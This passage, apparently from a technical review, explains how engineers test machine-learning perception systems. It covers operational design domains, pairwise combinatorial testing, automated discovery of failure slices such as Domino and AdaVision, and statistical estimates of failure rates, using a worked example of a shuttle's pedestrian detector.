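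Suppose there is one parameter, with *v* = 1. A condition one unit away from the only anchor has an affinity of about 0.61. A second anchor one unit away on the other side brings the combined value to 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the condition is inside the domain only if both anchors exist.

The DLR researchers tested the method on preliminary versions of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-warning system whose domain they already knew. With the threshold set for a 10% share, over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain. However, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the domain for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% limit applies to conditions distributed as in the recordings, and the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain.

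In another test, a region was removed from the data to see whether the method would exclude it. A *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it also had examples from the region marked as outside.

If the shuttle's engineers have only three pictures of wet evenings, the method will probably place most such evenings outside the derived domain, and this corner case will drop out of the test plan untested. With five thousand pictures, wet evenings will be inside the domain even if the detector still misses four people in ten. The DLR researchers acknowledge that their domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. They offer it as an aid to experts, not a replacement, and it can show experts where the domain they defined differs from the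 available data.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Once engineers have a description, they have to decide how many cells to test. For the shuttle, they might choose six attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Full daylight, low sun, dusk | 3 |
| Rain | None, light, moderate, heavy | 4 |
| Place | Open road, junction, crossing, bus stop | 4 |
| Clothing | Light, medium, dark | 3 |
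| Distance | Near, middle, far | 3 |
| Part of the body hidden | None, up to half, more than half | 3 |

This gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 cells. With 50 labelled pictures in each, the engineers would need 64,800 pictures, many showing scenes that rarely occur. *Combinatorial testing* reduces the number by covering every combination of values for a few conditions at a time, instead of for all six.

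The tool for this is a *covering array*, a table with one row for each test and one column for each attribute. It has strength *t* if, for any *t* columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* calls *t* the interaction strength. In *pairwise testing*, *t* is 2.

The shuttle's six attributes have 166 pairs of values, and each test covers 15 of them. Rain and place alone have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and each test covers only one of these, so the engineers need at least 16 tests. A standard mathematical construction shows that 25 are enough.

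A smaller example shows what such a set can miss. If light, weather and clothing have two values each, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Light | Weather | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Light |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Dark |
| 3 | Dusk | Dry | Dark |
| 4 | Dusk | Rain | Light |

The set includes dusk with rain, dusk with dark clothing, and rain with dark clothing, but never all three together. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) use a table with the same pattern for software that must run on two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols.

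In the full example, light, rain and clothing have 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 three-way combinations. A set of 25 tests can cover at most 25 of them, so it leaves at least 11 untested, and the wet evening may be one of them. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 tests.

### Gaps in vision datasets

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied the technique at the engineering company Bosch. They described their first example, a child crossing the road in front of a car, using ten attributes, including time of day, fog, street condition and the child's contrast with the background. The attributes' values had 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after they ruled out wet or icy roads without reflections. The program PICT covered every allowed pair of values with 21 tests and every allowed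 three-way combination with 73.

The team already had eight simulated scenes, which covered 54.5% of the pairs, and PICT covered the rest with 15 more. In another example, with 15 attributes of roads and lanes, there were 1.8 trillion possible combinations, but 420 tests covered every pair of values. When Gladisch and colleagues added road friction as a sixteenth attribute, they could keep the old tests and add 63.

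They also compared the planned tests for the crossing scene with random ones. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 of the 321 pairs and 50 missed about three, while 100 usually covered all of them. Random testing therefore did quite well, but it needed several times as many tests and couldn't guarantee full coverage. The comparison probably makes unplanned data collection look better than it is, because the random tests drew from the whole list of combinations, whereas a car on the road meets far more dry days than icy ones.

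Checking existing datasets required knowing the conditions in each picture, but the datasets did not include enough of this information. The check used object labels instead, recording whether each type of object was present or absent. Cityscapes has 34 labels, which give 2,244 pairs of these values. Its training pictures covered 89.8% of the pairs and its validation pictures 82.9%. A larger dataset, from the Audi subsidiary AEV, covered 96.4% of its 2,812 pairs.

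Some of the gaps are harmless, including some of the largest in Cityscapes, which involved labels such as "licence plate" that never varied from picture to picture. Others could matter, such as the absence of tunnels from the validation pictures. High scores can also mislead. The 89.8% for Cityscapes covers only pairs of objects, and the dataset contains no bad weather, so an assessor interested in rain would need a list that includes weather.

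Gladisch and colleagues measured how well tests cover a description, not how many model errors the tests reveal. Their results show that pairwise testing takes little effort and finds gaps in a dataset, but not that a detector that passes the tests is safe in untested combinations of conditions. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose filling gaps in datasets with synthetic images guided by the system's requirements.

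### Evidence from ordinary software

The argument for testing only small combinations comes from studies of software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, report that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures in several kinds of software. If no fault needs more than *n* conditions, testing every combination of *n* values is effectively as good as testing everything.

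The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined 15 years of recall data for medical devices and reported that a single factor caused 65% of the software faults, and that one or two factors accounted for 96% (NIST, 2016). *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six factors. These findings are substantial evidence for pairwise testing of conventional programs, and for testing up to six-way combinations where a failure would be serious.

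A plausible reason for the pattern is that programmers write conditions such as "if altitude is zero and flow is below 2.2" and rarely combine seven at one point. A neural network has no line of code for rain or dark coats. Its output depends on all the pixels together, so nothing in its construction limits how many conditions must combine to cause a failure.

Kuhn and colleagues also limit the original argument to variables with a small set of discrete values and to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. The shuttle meets neither condition. Rain and light vary continuously, even though the engineers have divided them into three or four values, and the shuttle acts on a long sequence of frames.

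One test per combination is also too few for a learned model. The medical device fails every time its two settings are in the faulty range, so one test is enough to find the fault. The shuttle's detector, however, finds 60% of the people in the wet-evening cell, so a single picture from that cell will probably pass. If the results are independent, the probability that five pictures all pass is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues more broadly that results from combinatorial tests are not valid for a learned system without information about how often each condition occurs.

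Testing pairs of conditions is still useful if the engineers collect many pictures for each pair and compare the miss rates. If a third of the people they photograph at dusk in rain wear dark clothes, the detector will miss about 14% of that group, compared with 1% of all pedestrians. The engineers would then know to look for a third factor in the pictures taken at dusk in rain. The comparison requires a record of the conditions in every picture. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* obtains these records from large pretrained models and searches combinations of attributes for weak spots, while allowing for mistakes in the records.

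*CIT4DNN* applies combinatorial testing to the internal coordinates of a generative model, a short list of numbers that describes each picture, instead of to named attributes. This produces varied and rare inputs without a written description. However, an assessor cannot read "coordinate 7 is high" as an operating condition, so the method loses the main advantage of the third view.

### Retraining, monitoring or narrowing the domain

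Suppose the engineers add 200 pictures to the wet-evening cells and the detector misses the pedestrian in 80 of them. They can add similar pictures to the training set and test all the cells again, in case retraining has caused failures elsewhere. If more data do not help, they may have to keep the shuttle out of these conditions.

ISO 34503 allows manufacturers to widen or narrow a domain as development proceeds. A narrower domain makes a vehicle safer only if the vehicle, or a person supervising it, can detect the boundary. ISO therefore distinguishes the design domain from the *current operational domain*, the conditions around the vehicle at that moment. The system compares the two and should predict an exit from the design domain early enough to hand over to a person, stop safely or switch to a more limited mode.

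The operator cannot exclude only "dark-clothed pedestrians at dusk in rain", even though the engineers can describe this region exactly, because the shuttle would have to detect the pedestrians that its detector misses. The exclusion has to use conditions that the shuttle can measure without detecting pedestrians, such as light and rain. Excluding every kind of rain at dusk removes 324 of the 1,296 cells, although only the 108 with dark clothing caused the problem.

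The operator could slow the bus down instead. At 10 km/h, its braking distance is about a sixth of that at 25 km/h. But this helps only if the detector finds dark-clothed people once they are close, because a bus that never detects the pedestrian will not brake at any speed. The engineers can check this in the table of cells, which includes distance.

Narrowing the design domain also doesn't change the conditions in the town. ISO calls the conditions in which people expect to use a vehicle its *target operational domain*, and requires other safety measures if this is larger than the design domain. A shuttle that is halfway along its route when rain starts at dusk still has to get its passengers somewhere safe. Allowing heavy rain for a limited time, such as ISO's two minutes, could let it reach the next stop, if the engineers have also tested it in heavy rain for that long.

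All of this assumes that the failures share conditions somebody can name. If the detector misses a few people in every cell for reasons unrelated to the six attributes, there is no region to exclude.

### Domains for general-purpose AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposes an operational design domain for language models that answer questions on any subject, even though they have no route, weather or speed limit. Khlaaf argues that the risks of these systems are impossible to assess in general because they have too many uses. In aviation, regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than trying to approve a generic vehicle for every purpose.

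Her description has five categories:

- the application, with 17 examples such as law, finance and health;
- the people involved, from end users to those whose data trained the model;
- the "vector", or part of the system through which harm may arise, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, with 19 examples including age, disability and language;
- the assets an organisation needs to protect, such as data and money.

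Assessors work through these categories for each intended use, list the hazards, and rate each by severity and likelihood. Khlaaf does not specify how to estimate likelihood, which she regards as an unsolved problem for AI systems.

The proposal gives assessors a systematic way to look for hazards, but its categories do not set a boundary as ISO's attributes do. Unlike rainfall, "law" has no unit or limit, and a question about a divorce may be legal, financial and medical at once. The applications and protected characteristics alone give 17 × 19 = 323 pairs, and each pair covers an unlimited number of questions.

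Recognising the boundary in use is also difficult. A company can say its assistant is only for summarising contracts, but a user can still paste in a question about medication. The company then needs a filter to detect out-of-scope questions, and if the filter is another learned model, it will make errors too. The boundary is easier to enforce when the surrounding software restricts what users can enter, for example to an uploaded contract and a choice of three summary lengths.

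In ISO 34503, the closest parallel to a chatbot offered for any purpose is a car designed to drive everywhere, which has an unlimited domain. Khlaaf proposes assessing each use separately. A hospital could then assess the chatbot for writing discharge letters, but its assessment would not cover a law firm that uses the same model to draft contracts.

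## The view that failures should be found as groups of similar inputs

The shuttle's detector missed 100 of its 10,000 test pedestrians. A single miss could have many explanations, such as the pedestrian's dark coat, the rain, a lamp post behind her or a badly drawn label. If 40 of the 100 misses are people in dark clothes at dusk in rain, most other explanations become unlikely. An engineer can also test a group by collecting new pictures that fit its description and counting how many people the detector misses. Repeating the count after a repair shows whether the repair worked.

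Researchers who hold the fourth view therefore start from a model's failures and look for bad *slices*, groups of inputs that share a describable property and that the model gets wrong unusually often.

Examining the worst errors individually can be misleading. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) studied a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They ranked the reviews by loss, which is largest for confident wrong answers. The top reviews were almost all mislabelled, including one that called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars. Training the model to agree with those labels would have made it worse. When they looked for groups with high loss instead, the first group consisted of Spanish reviews, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had learned only from English sentences.

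### Trying combinations of labelled attributes

If every picture comes with a record of the light, rain and clothing, a program can try combinations of these attributes to find where a model fails. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes such a program, Slice Finder. It defines a slice by attribute values, such as "light = dusk and rain = heavy", and compares the model's losses in the slice with those in the rest of the data.

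The first is the *effect size*, which measures how large the difference is:

effect size = √2 × (*L*ₛ − *L*ᵣ) / √(*v*ₛ + *v*ᵣ)

Here *L* is the average loss and *v* is the variance of the losses. The subscript *s* stands for the slice and *r* for the rest. The second test, Welch's t-test, checks whether chance could explain the difference in average loss. It divides *L*ₛ − *L*ᵣ by √(*v*ₛ/*n*ₛ + *v*ᵣ/*n*ᵣ), where *n* is the number of examples.

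If a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a detection as 0, the average losses in the wet-evening example are 0.40 and 0.006, with variances of 0.24 and 0.006. The effect size is about 1.1, which is large by the common rule of thumb of 0.8. The t-value is about 8, which would almost never occur by chance. Both tests are necessary because a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in a big enough dataset, and a tiny slice can show a huge difference by luck.

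Slice Finder starts with single attributes and adds another only to slices that have not yet qualified. This keeps the descriptions short, but the search can stop too early. In the earlier example, the detector missed about 14% of people out at dusk in rain, which gives that slice an effect size of about 0.53. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, the program would report "dusk and rain" and never split it further to find the coat. The engineer would have to raise the threshold or examine the slice by hand.

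Chung and colleagues tried the program on a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The largest problematic slice, married people, contained 14,065 of about 30,000 records and had an effect size of 0.58. This is useful to know, but a slice with nearly half the data is too large to be a corner case. Another slice consisted of the 94 people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103. Although this slice is easy to describe, it is hard to explain why the model does worse on it.

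Experts can also propose the groups. In *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline*, Tülleners, Moers and colleagues (2023) listed situations that they expected to trouble a car's sensors. One was a traffic jam, defined as at least ten vehicles moving in the same direction as a slow-moving car. A program then finds matching scenes in a driving dataset, and a case counts as confirmed if the detector misses an object there. This is a sensible check on lists drawn up in advance, but detectors miss some objects in all conditions, so engineers still have to compare the miss rate in these scenes with the rate elsewhere. The labels can also be too coarse to find some groups, such as food trucks in a dataset that labels every large vehicle "truck".

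### Slices that look bad by chance

A program that tests thousands of slices will flag some as bad even if none are. Chung and colleagues point out that if each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of producing at least one.

Suppose the shuttle's detector missed exactly 1% of people in all conditions. The engineers test it on 50 pictures for each of their 1,296 combinations of conditions. The probability of three or more misses in 50 pictures is about 1.4%, so around 18 combinations would show a miss rate of at least 6% by chance, and an engineer who saw only those could easily invent a reason for each.

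The simplest protection is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. A combination would then count as bad only if it had at least six misses in 50. The wet evening, with about 20, would easily exceed that threshold. But a combination with a true miss rate of 5%, five times the average, would reach it only about 4% of the time. With so few pictures, avoiding false alarms this way means overlooking most moderate weaknesses.

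Slice Finder uses a less strict method called *alpha-investing*. The program starts with a small budget of permitted error, spends it on tests, and earns some back whenever a test finds a slice significant. The number of tests doesn't have to be set in advance, so an engineer can keep asking for more slices. Chung and colleagues spend the whole budget on each test because they expect to find the real problems early, among the largest slices with the fewest attributes. A slice that needs three attributes, like the wet evening, is tested late, and the budget may have run out by then. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a search that tests the most promising slices first and ignores any below a minimum size.

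### Finding groups without attribute labels

Most pictures are not labeled with the weather or people's clothing. Slice-discovery programs therefore group pictures by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a network computes from them, on the assumption that similar pictures have similar lists. The programs still need the correct answer for each picture to identify where the model failed.

The Spotlight method of d'Eon and colleagues searches the embeddings from the model's last hidden layer for an area with a high average loss. It gives picture *i*, with embedding *x*ᵢ, the weight

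*k*ᵢ = max(1 − *τ*‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*‖², 0)

where *μ* is the centre of the spotlight and *τ* sets how narrow it is. With a single coordinate, *μ* = 5 and *τ* = 1, a picture at 5 has a weight of 1, one at 5.5 has 0.75, and one at 6 or beyond has 0. The program adjusts *μ* and *τ* to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the sum of the weights above a minimum *S*. Without that minimum, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst picture. To find further groups, the program reduces the losses of the pictures it has already covered and searches again.

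For images, d'Eon and colleagues set *S* to 2% of the data. On the shuttle's test set that means a total weight of 200, but only 100 people belong to the wet-evening group. The spotlight would have to include at least 100 others, which would lower the miss rate from 40% to about 20%. That would still stand out, but a much smaller group might not.

For a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces, the first three spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow or partly covered. The next two contained Black faces in poor light and Asian faces, although the program had no labels for age or race. But the program can group pictures only by properties that the model's last layer represents. If the shuttle's detector has learned nothing about coats, pictures of dark coats may be scattered among all the others.

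Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, avoid this problem by taking embeddings from a separate network. CLIP, which they use for everyday photographs, learned from pairs of pictures and captions and assigns similar lists of numbers to a picture and to words that describe it. Domino then fits a *mixture model*, which treats the data as several overlapping groups. It chooses the groups to maximise

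Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*j*) × *P*(*z*ᵢ | *j*) × *P*(*y*ᵢ | *j*)^*γ* × *P*(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)^*γ*

Here *P*(*j*) is the share of the data in group *j*. The other factors are the probabilities, within that group, of the picture's embedding *z*ᵢ, its correct label *y*ᵢ and the model's answer *ŷ*ᵢ. The constant *γ* sets how much weight the labels and answers get compared with the picture's appearance.

Suppose pictures of pedestrians fall into two groups. Group A has 90% of the pictures, and the detector misses 1% of its pedestrians. Group B has 10%, and the detector misses 80%. A new picture shows a missed pedestrian, and its embedding has a density of 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B. With *γ* = 0, only appearance and group size count, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for B, so the picture has a 75% probability of belonging to A. With *γ* = 1, each value is also multiplied by the group's miss rate,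 which gives 0.0009 and 0.024, so the picture has a 96% probability of belonging to B. If *γ* is too high, Domino groups unrelated inputs together only because the model fails on them.

Domino names a group by averaging the embeddings of its inputs and subtracting the average embedding for the group's most common class, so that a group made up mostly of pedestrians is not just named "pedestrian". It then picks the phrase with the closest embedding to the result from a list of thousands.

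Text can be grouped similarly. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the Spotlight method picked out those on packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest loss, but d'Eon and colleagues found little structure beyond the topics. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead groups a language model's test questions by the capabilities they test. It arranges these capabilities in a tree, describes each in words, and reports the branches where the model does badly. Narrow branches help more in identifying the cause of a failure, but they contain fewer questions than broad ones, so their scores are less reliable.

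### Tests with known weaknesses

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how many a program that searches for them has missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known group of inputs on which the model does badly. The group may be rare in the training data, its labels may often be wrong, or the model may rely on a misleading clue. For example, models trained to detect collapsed lungs have learned to look for the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they tend to miss the condition in untreated patients.

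Domino found the known group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first name it suggested for the group was right in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. Its advantage over other methods also depended on the type, and for misleading clues in photographs it did worse than simply sorting the pictures by their correct label and the model's answer. Sorting works here because the model's mistakes already separate the pictures that have the clue from those that lack it.

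A network may also have weaknesses that the researchers did not plan, and a program that correctly reports one of these will appear to be wrong. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) therefore used simple artificial pictures of coloured shapes in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They trained a network to detect squares and deliberately mislabelled the training pictures in certain groups, such as those with both a square and a circle. They then confirmed that the network was about 99% accurate outside these groups and almost always wrong inside them.

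Because they knew every weakness, they could compute two rates. The *discovery rate* is the share of the planted weaknesses that a program's groups cover, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of its groups that belong to no planted weakness. If a network has three weaknesses and a program returns five groups, three of which cover two of the weaknesses while the other two match none, the rates are 2/3 and 2/5. Plumb and colleagues also introduced a program, PlaneSpot, which reduces the model's embeddings to two coordinates before grouping them. Across 100 such networks and further tests with real photographs, PlaneSpot was competitive with the older programs and often did better. But a network that fails on nearly every picture in a group has a far more obvious weakness than the shuttle's detector, which still finds most of the people in its worst group.

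### Whether the groups help people

A program outputs a set of pictures, and a person has to work out what they have in common. Because the program selects failures, the error rate within the set is a poor estimate of the error rate on all pictures with the same feature. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A program that returns only the other 10% could convince an engineer that the model always fails on such pictures.

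In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from groups of similar inputs. They showed 15 participants 40 groups of photographs that Domino and PlaneSpot had picked out as weaknesses of an object detector, along with random samples of the detector's errors for comparison. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the detector was weak. For each description, the researchers collected up to 40 new matching photographs and compared the detector's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the object in general.

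Participants' descriptions were more likely to be correct when they saw groups from Domino or PlaneSpot than when they saw random errors. But whether a description was correct had no significant association with how many pictures in the group matched it. Different participants also often described the same group differently.

In the shuttle example, suppose 18 of the 20 pictures in a group show someone with an umbrella. "People with umbrellas" describes the group well, but the detector may find nearly everyone who carries an umbrella in daylight. The umbrellas are there because it was raining. Testing 40 pictures of umbrellas first could keep an engineer from wasting money on a thousand. Earlier studies often judged slice-discovery programs by whether their groups looked coherent, which now seems a weak test.

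### Searching with a person in the loop

AdaVision, which Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) present in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, makes this checking part of the search:

1. The user describes a group in words, such as "stop sign".
2. The program uses CLIP to find matching pictures among five billion from the web, and runs the model on them.
3. The user marks some results as right, wrong or off-topic. Off-topic pictures include any that the system would not meet in practice, so the shuttle's engineers could exclude blizzards.
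4. The program looks for more pictures that resemble both the description and the failures, and the user refines the description.
5. When a group is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones, based on those that produced many failures.

In a 40-person study, users found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a plain CLIP search. Twelve found at least two separate weaknesses with AdaVision, compared with one using the plain search. One discovery was that a commercial Google detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

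Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on two image classifiers, using six kinds of object. They took five groups per object from each method and tested the classifiers on new pictures that matched the groups' descriptions. The table shows the average failure rates, with a range for Domino that covers two ways of writing the descriptions.

| Pictures | Failures, ViT-H/14 (stronger) | Failures, ResNet-50 (weaker) |
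|---|---|---|
| Any photo of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Groups from Domino | 7.3–8.6% | 20.4–25.5% |
| Groups from AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These figures leave out Domino's unusable descriptions, such as "A photo of skiing at sandal", which made up 62% of the total with one way of writing them and 33% with the other. But Domino was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its validation set had only 50 pictures per object, and the stronger model failed on about 11% of these, leaving roughly six errors per object to group. AdaVision had billions of pictures and a person's time. The result may reflect the small test set as much as the difference between the two methods.

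The groups also helped with repairs. Gao and colleagues retrained the stronger model on 600 pictures from AdaVision's groups, and its accuracy on new pictures from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Its overall accuracy stayed the same, and it did not get worse on the related groups they checked for side effects. However, retraining on 600 ordinary web pictures of the same objects raised the accuracy to 82.5%, so about half the gain was possible without knowing the model's weaknesses. To retrain the shuttle's detector this way, someone would also have to draw boxes around the pedestrians, because AdaVision records only whether the detector was right.

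Web collections may contain few pictures of a rare group. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) instead generate pictures from text prompts, and use combinatorial testing to choose which combinations of properties to try. This could supply any number of pictures of dark coats at dusk, but failures on them matter only if the pictures are realistic enough.

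### A failing heart scan

In medicine, one badly analysed patient can matter a great deal. *Toward Detecting and Addressing Corner Cases* (Rajamani, Rajamani and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that outlines the left ventricle, right ventricle and heart muscle in magnetic-resonance scans. The usual measure is the *Dice score*, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 160/200 = 0.8.

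Researchers normally report the average score over all patients, which here was 0.912 for the left ventricle. One scan of Patient 57 scored 0.352, but in a set of 40 scans, such a failure would lower the average by only about 0.014. Rajamani and colleagues therefore treat each scan's three scores as a point and flag the outliers. This method singled out Patient 57's scan. In four of its eight cross-sectional slices, the network had mistaken the left ventricle for muscle and the muscle for the right ventricle, producing an anatomically impossible arrangement.

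A heart specialist noticed that the patient had unusually prominent papillary muscles, which project into the ventricle, and suggested that the training data contained too few such hearts. The explanation is plausible but rests on one patient, and Rajamani and colleagues say it needs checking in larger databases. Researchers would do this with the method Johnson's team used, collecting other patients with prominent papillary muscles and measuring the network's scores on them.

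The repair has the same limitation. During training, Patient 57's score for the left ventricle jumped by 72 percentage points between two successive saved versions of the network, while the average changed smoothly. Rajamani and colleagues discarded the versions in which this patient's scores were outliers and used the last remaining one. The patient's left-ventricle score rose to 0.798, and the averages over all patients improved slightly too. But they measured the patient's improvement on the same person they had used to choose the version, so the repair might not help the next patient with similar muscles.

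## The view that only a failure rate over the domain shows whether a model works

After the repair, the network outlined Patient 57's heart better, but Rajamani and colleagues still could not say how many of the next thousand patients' hearts it would outline incorrectly. Researchers who hold the fifth view want to know that number, so they use individual failures as data to estimate how often a model fails under the conditions in which it will be used.

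Hans-Werner Wiesbrock argues for this view in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from September 2026. A learned model gives the answer it rates as most probable, so it will sometimes be wrong, and a persistent tester can always expect to find a counterexample. Programmers can trace a failed test of ordinary software to a line of code and correct it, but a neural network has no such line. A network that misclassifies one picture in 10,000 may still satisfy its users. Wiesbrock and Grossmann had already argued in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) that testers cannot treat a failed test of a learned system directly as a bug to correct.

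This view underrates repairs. Gao and colleagues showed that retraining can improve a model on a whole group of inputs. But a single failure does not show whether a model is good enough, and neither does a long list of failures unless the tests reflect how often each condition occurs.

Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The developer promises 90% accuracy in Germany, and two testers check this with 1,000 pictures each. The first uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%, while the second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both count correctly, but neither measures the accuracy promised for Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats. On that mix, the classifier's accuracy is 90.7%.

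### Adding frequencies to an ontology

Wiesbrock's remedy is a *probabilistically extended ontology*, which divides the domain into cells and gives each cell a probability. If 3/7 of the pictures show dogs and a third of dogs are black, the cell "black dog" has a probability of 1/7. A program draws cells at random according to these probabilities and then picks exact values within each one, such as 87 km/h from a range of 50 to 150. A simulator can turn the result into a test. Combinatorial testing would include about as many black dogs as yellow ones, whatever their actual proportions.

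Engineers should keep dividing the cells until the model's failure rate is probably the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock calls this the *uniformity hypothesis* and admits that it can hardly be achieved systematically.

A street has too many combinations of conditions for anyone to write down a probability for each, so engineers state how often each value occurs by itself, for example from weather records, and describe the dependencies separately. Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 10% of the time. If the two were independent, it would be warm and snowy 7% of the time. If engineers add the rule that snow never falls in warm weather, the program assigns 10% to cold with snow, 20% to cold without snow and 70% to warm without snow. For looser dependencies, such as temperature and time of day, engineers draw a curve. The program finds the combined distribution that lies closest to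 the curve while keeping both sets of frequencies, and a noise setting lets the distribution spread out around the curve.

Dependencies between conditions matter a great deal for corner cases. Suppose the shuttle spends 10% of its running time in dusk and 20% in rain. Rain at dusk could then take up anywhere from 0 to 10% of the running time, and would take up 2% if the two were independent. The frequency of rain at dusk therefore depends mostly on the relation the engineers describe, which they may know less well than the average rainfall. They can check that relation against records where these exist.

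Wiesbrock's example is a simplified railway with weather, signals, stations, woods and two roads that cross the track. The cars do not slow down near the crossing, although real drivers usually would. He reports that in earlier experiments with a simple example, tests based on even rough frequencies worked significantly better than combinatorial testing, but he leaves a thorough trial on an AI system to future work. There is good reason to want representative tests, but there is little evidence so far that engineers can describe a busy street accurately enough to produce them.

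Teams that already have labelled tests in the wrong proportions can reweight the results. The first tester above would multiply the accuracy on cats by 4/7 and the accuracy on dogs by 3/7, then add the results to get 90.7%. The standard error of this estimate is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions, because 3/7 of the weight falls on only 100 dogs. Reweighting also can't supply results for a cell that has no tests.

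### When to stop testing

With representative tests, engineers can decide in advance how many they need. Let *p*₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the rate they expect, which Wiesbrock sets at half of *p*₀. The number of tests is then

*n* ≥ (*z*ₐ√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*ᵦ√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here *z*ₐ depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a good model and *z*ᵦ on the accepted risk of passing a bad one. Both are 1.645 if each risk is 5%. If the shuttle's operator tolerates a miss rate of 1% and expects 0.5%, the engineers need about 3,130 pictures, and the detector passes if it misses at most about 22 people.

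A test that allows no failures needs far fewer pictures. If a system fails on each picture independently with probability *p*, it passes all *n* pictures with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to *e*^(−*np*), which equals 5% when *np* = ln 20, or about 3. A system with a failure rate above about 3/*n* would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing them all, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/*n*.

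The commercial trucking planner that Warner and colleagues tested had no collisions in 2,000 random runs. The upper bound on its collision rate is 3/2,000, or about 0.15% per run, so the result is compatible with one collision in every 670 simulated cut-ins. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that testers would need three billion runs without a failure to establish a limit of one failure in a billion runs.

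To show a success rate of 99%, the exact formula requires 299 tests without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. This is about a tenth of the 3,130 pictures above, but a good system is much more likely to fail the shorter test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing it, compared with about 95% for the longer test.

Showing 99% separately in each of the shuttle's 1,296 cells would take 1,296 × 299 = 387,504 pictures, again without a miss. The 95% confidence would apply to each cell by itself. To have 95% confidence in all the cells at once, the engineers would need 1,012 pictures per cell under the Bonferroni correction, or about 1.3 million in total. The detector would also be very unlikely to pass. It finds 99.4% of the people outside the wet-evening group. At that rate, its chance of a perfect score in any one cell is 17% with 299 pictures and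 about 0.2% with 1,012.

All these figures assume independent tests. A thousand successive frames of the same pedestrian are almost the same test repeated, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand pictures of different people.

They also assume that the testers do not use the results to decide when to stop. If a detector misses exactly 1% of people, it has a 5% chance of passing the 299-picture test. If the engineers restart the count after every miss, without changing the detector, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Ray and Thakkar warn that ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem, because they are valid only when the number of tests is fixed beforehand. They instead use a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval after every test. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true rate, so the tester may stop at any time. The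 intervals are somewhat wider than ordinary ones.

### Drawing more tests from dangerous conditions

Random tests mostly repeat what a good system already does well. *Importance sampling* takes more tests from dangerous conditions and then corrects for having done so:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

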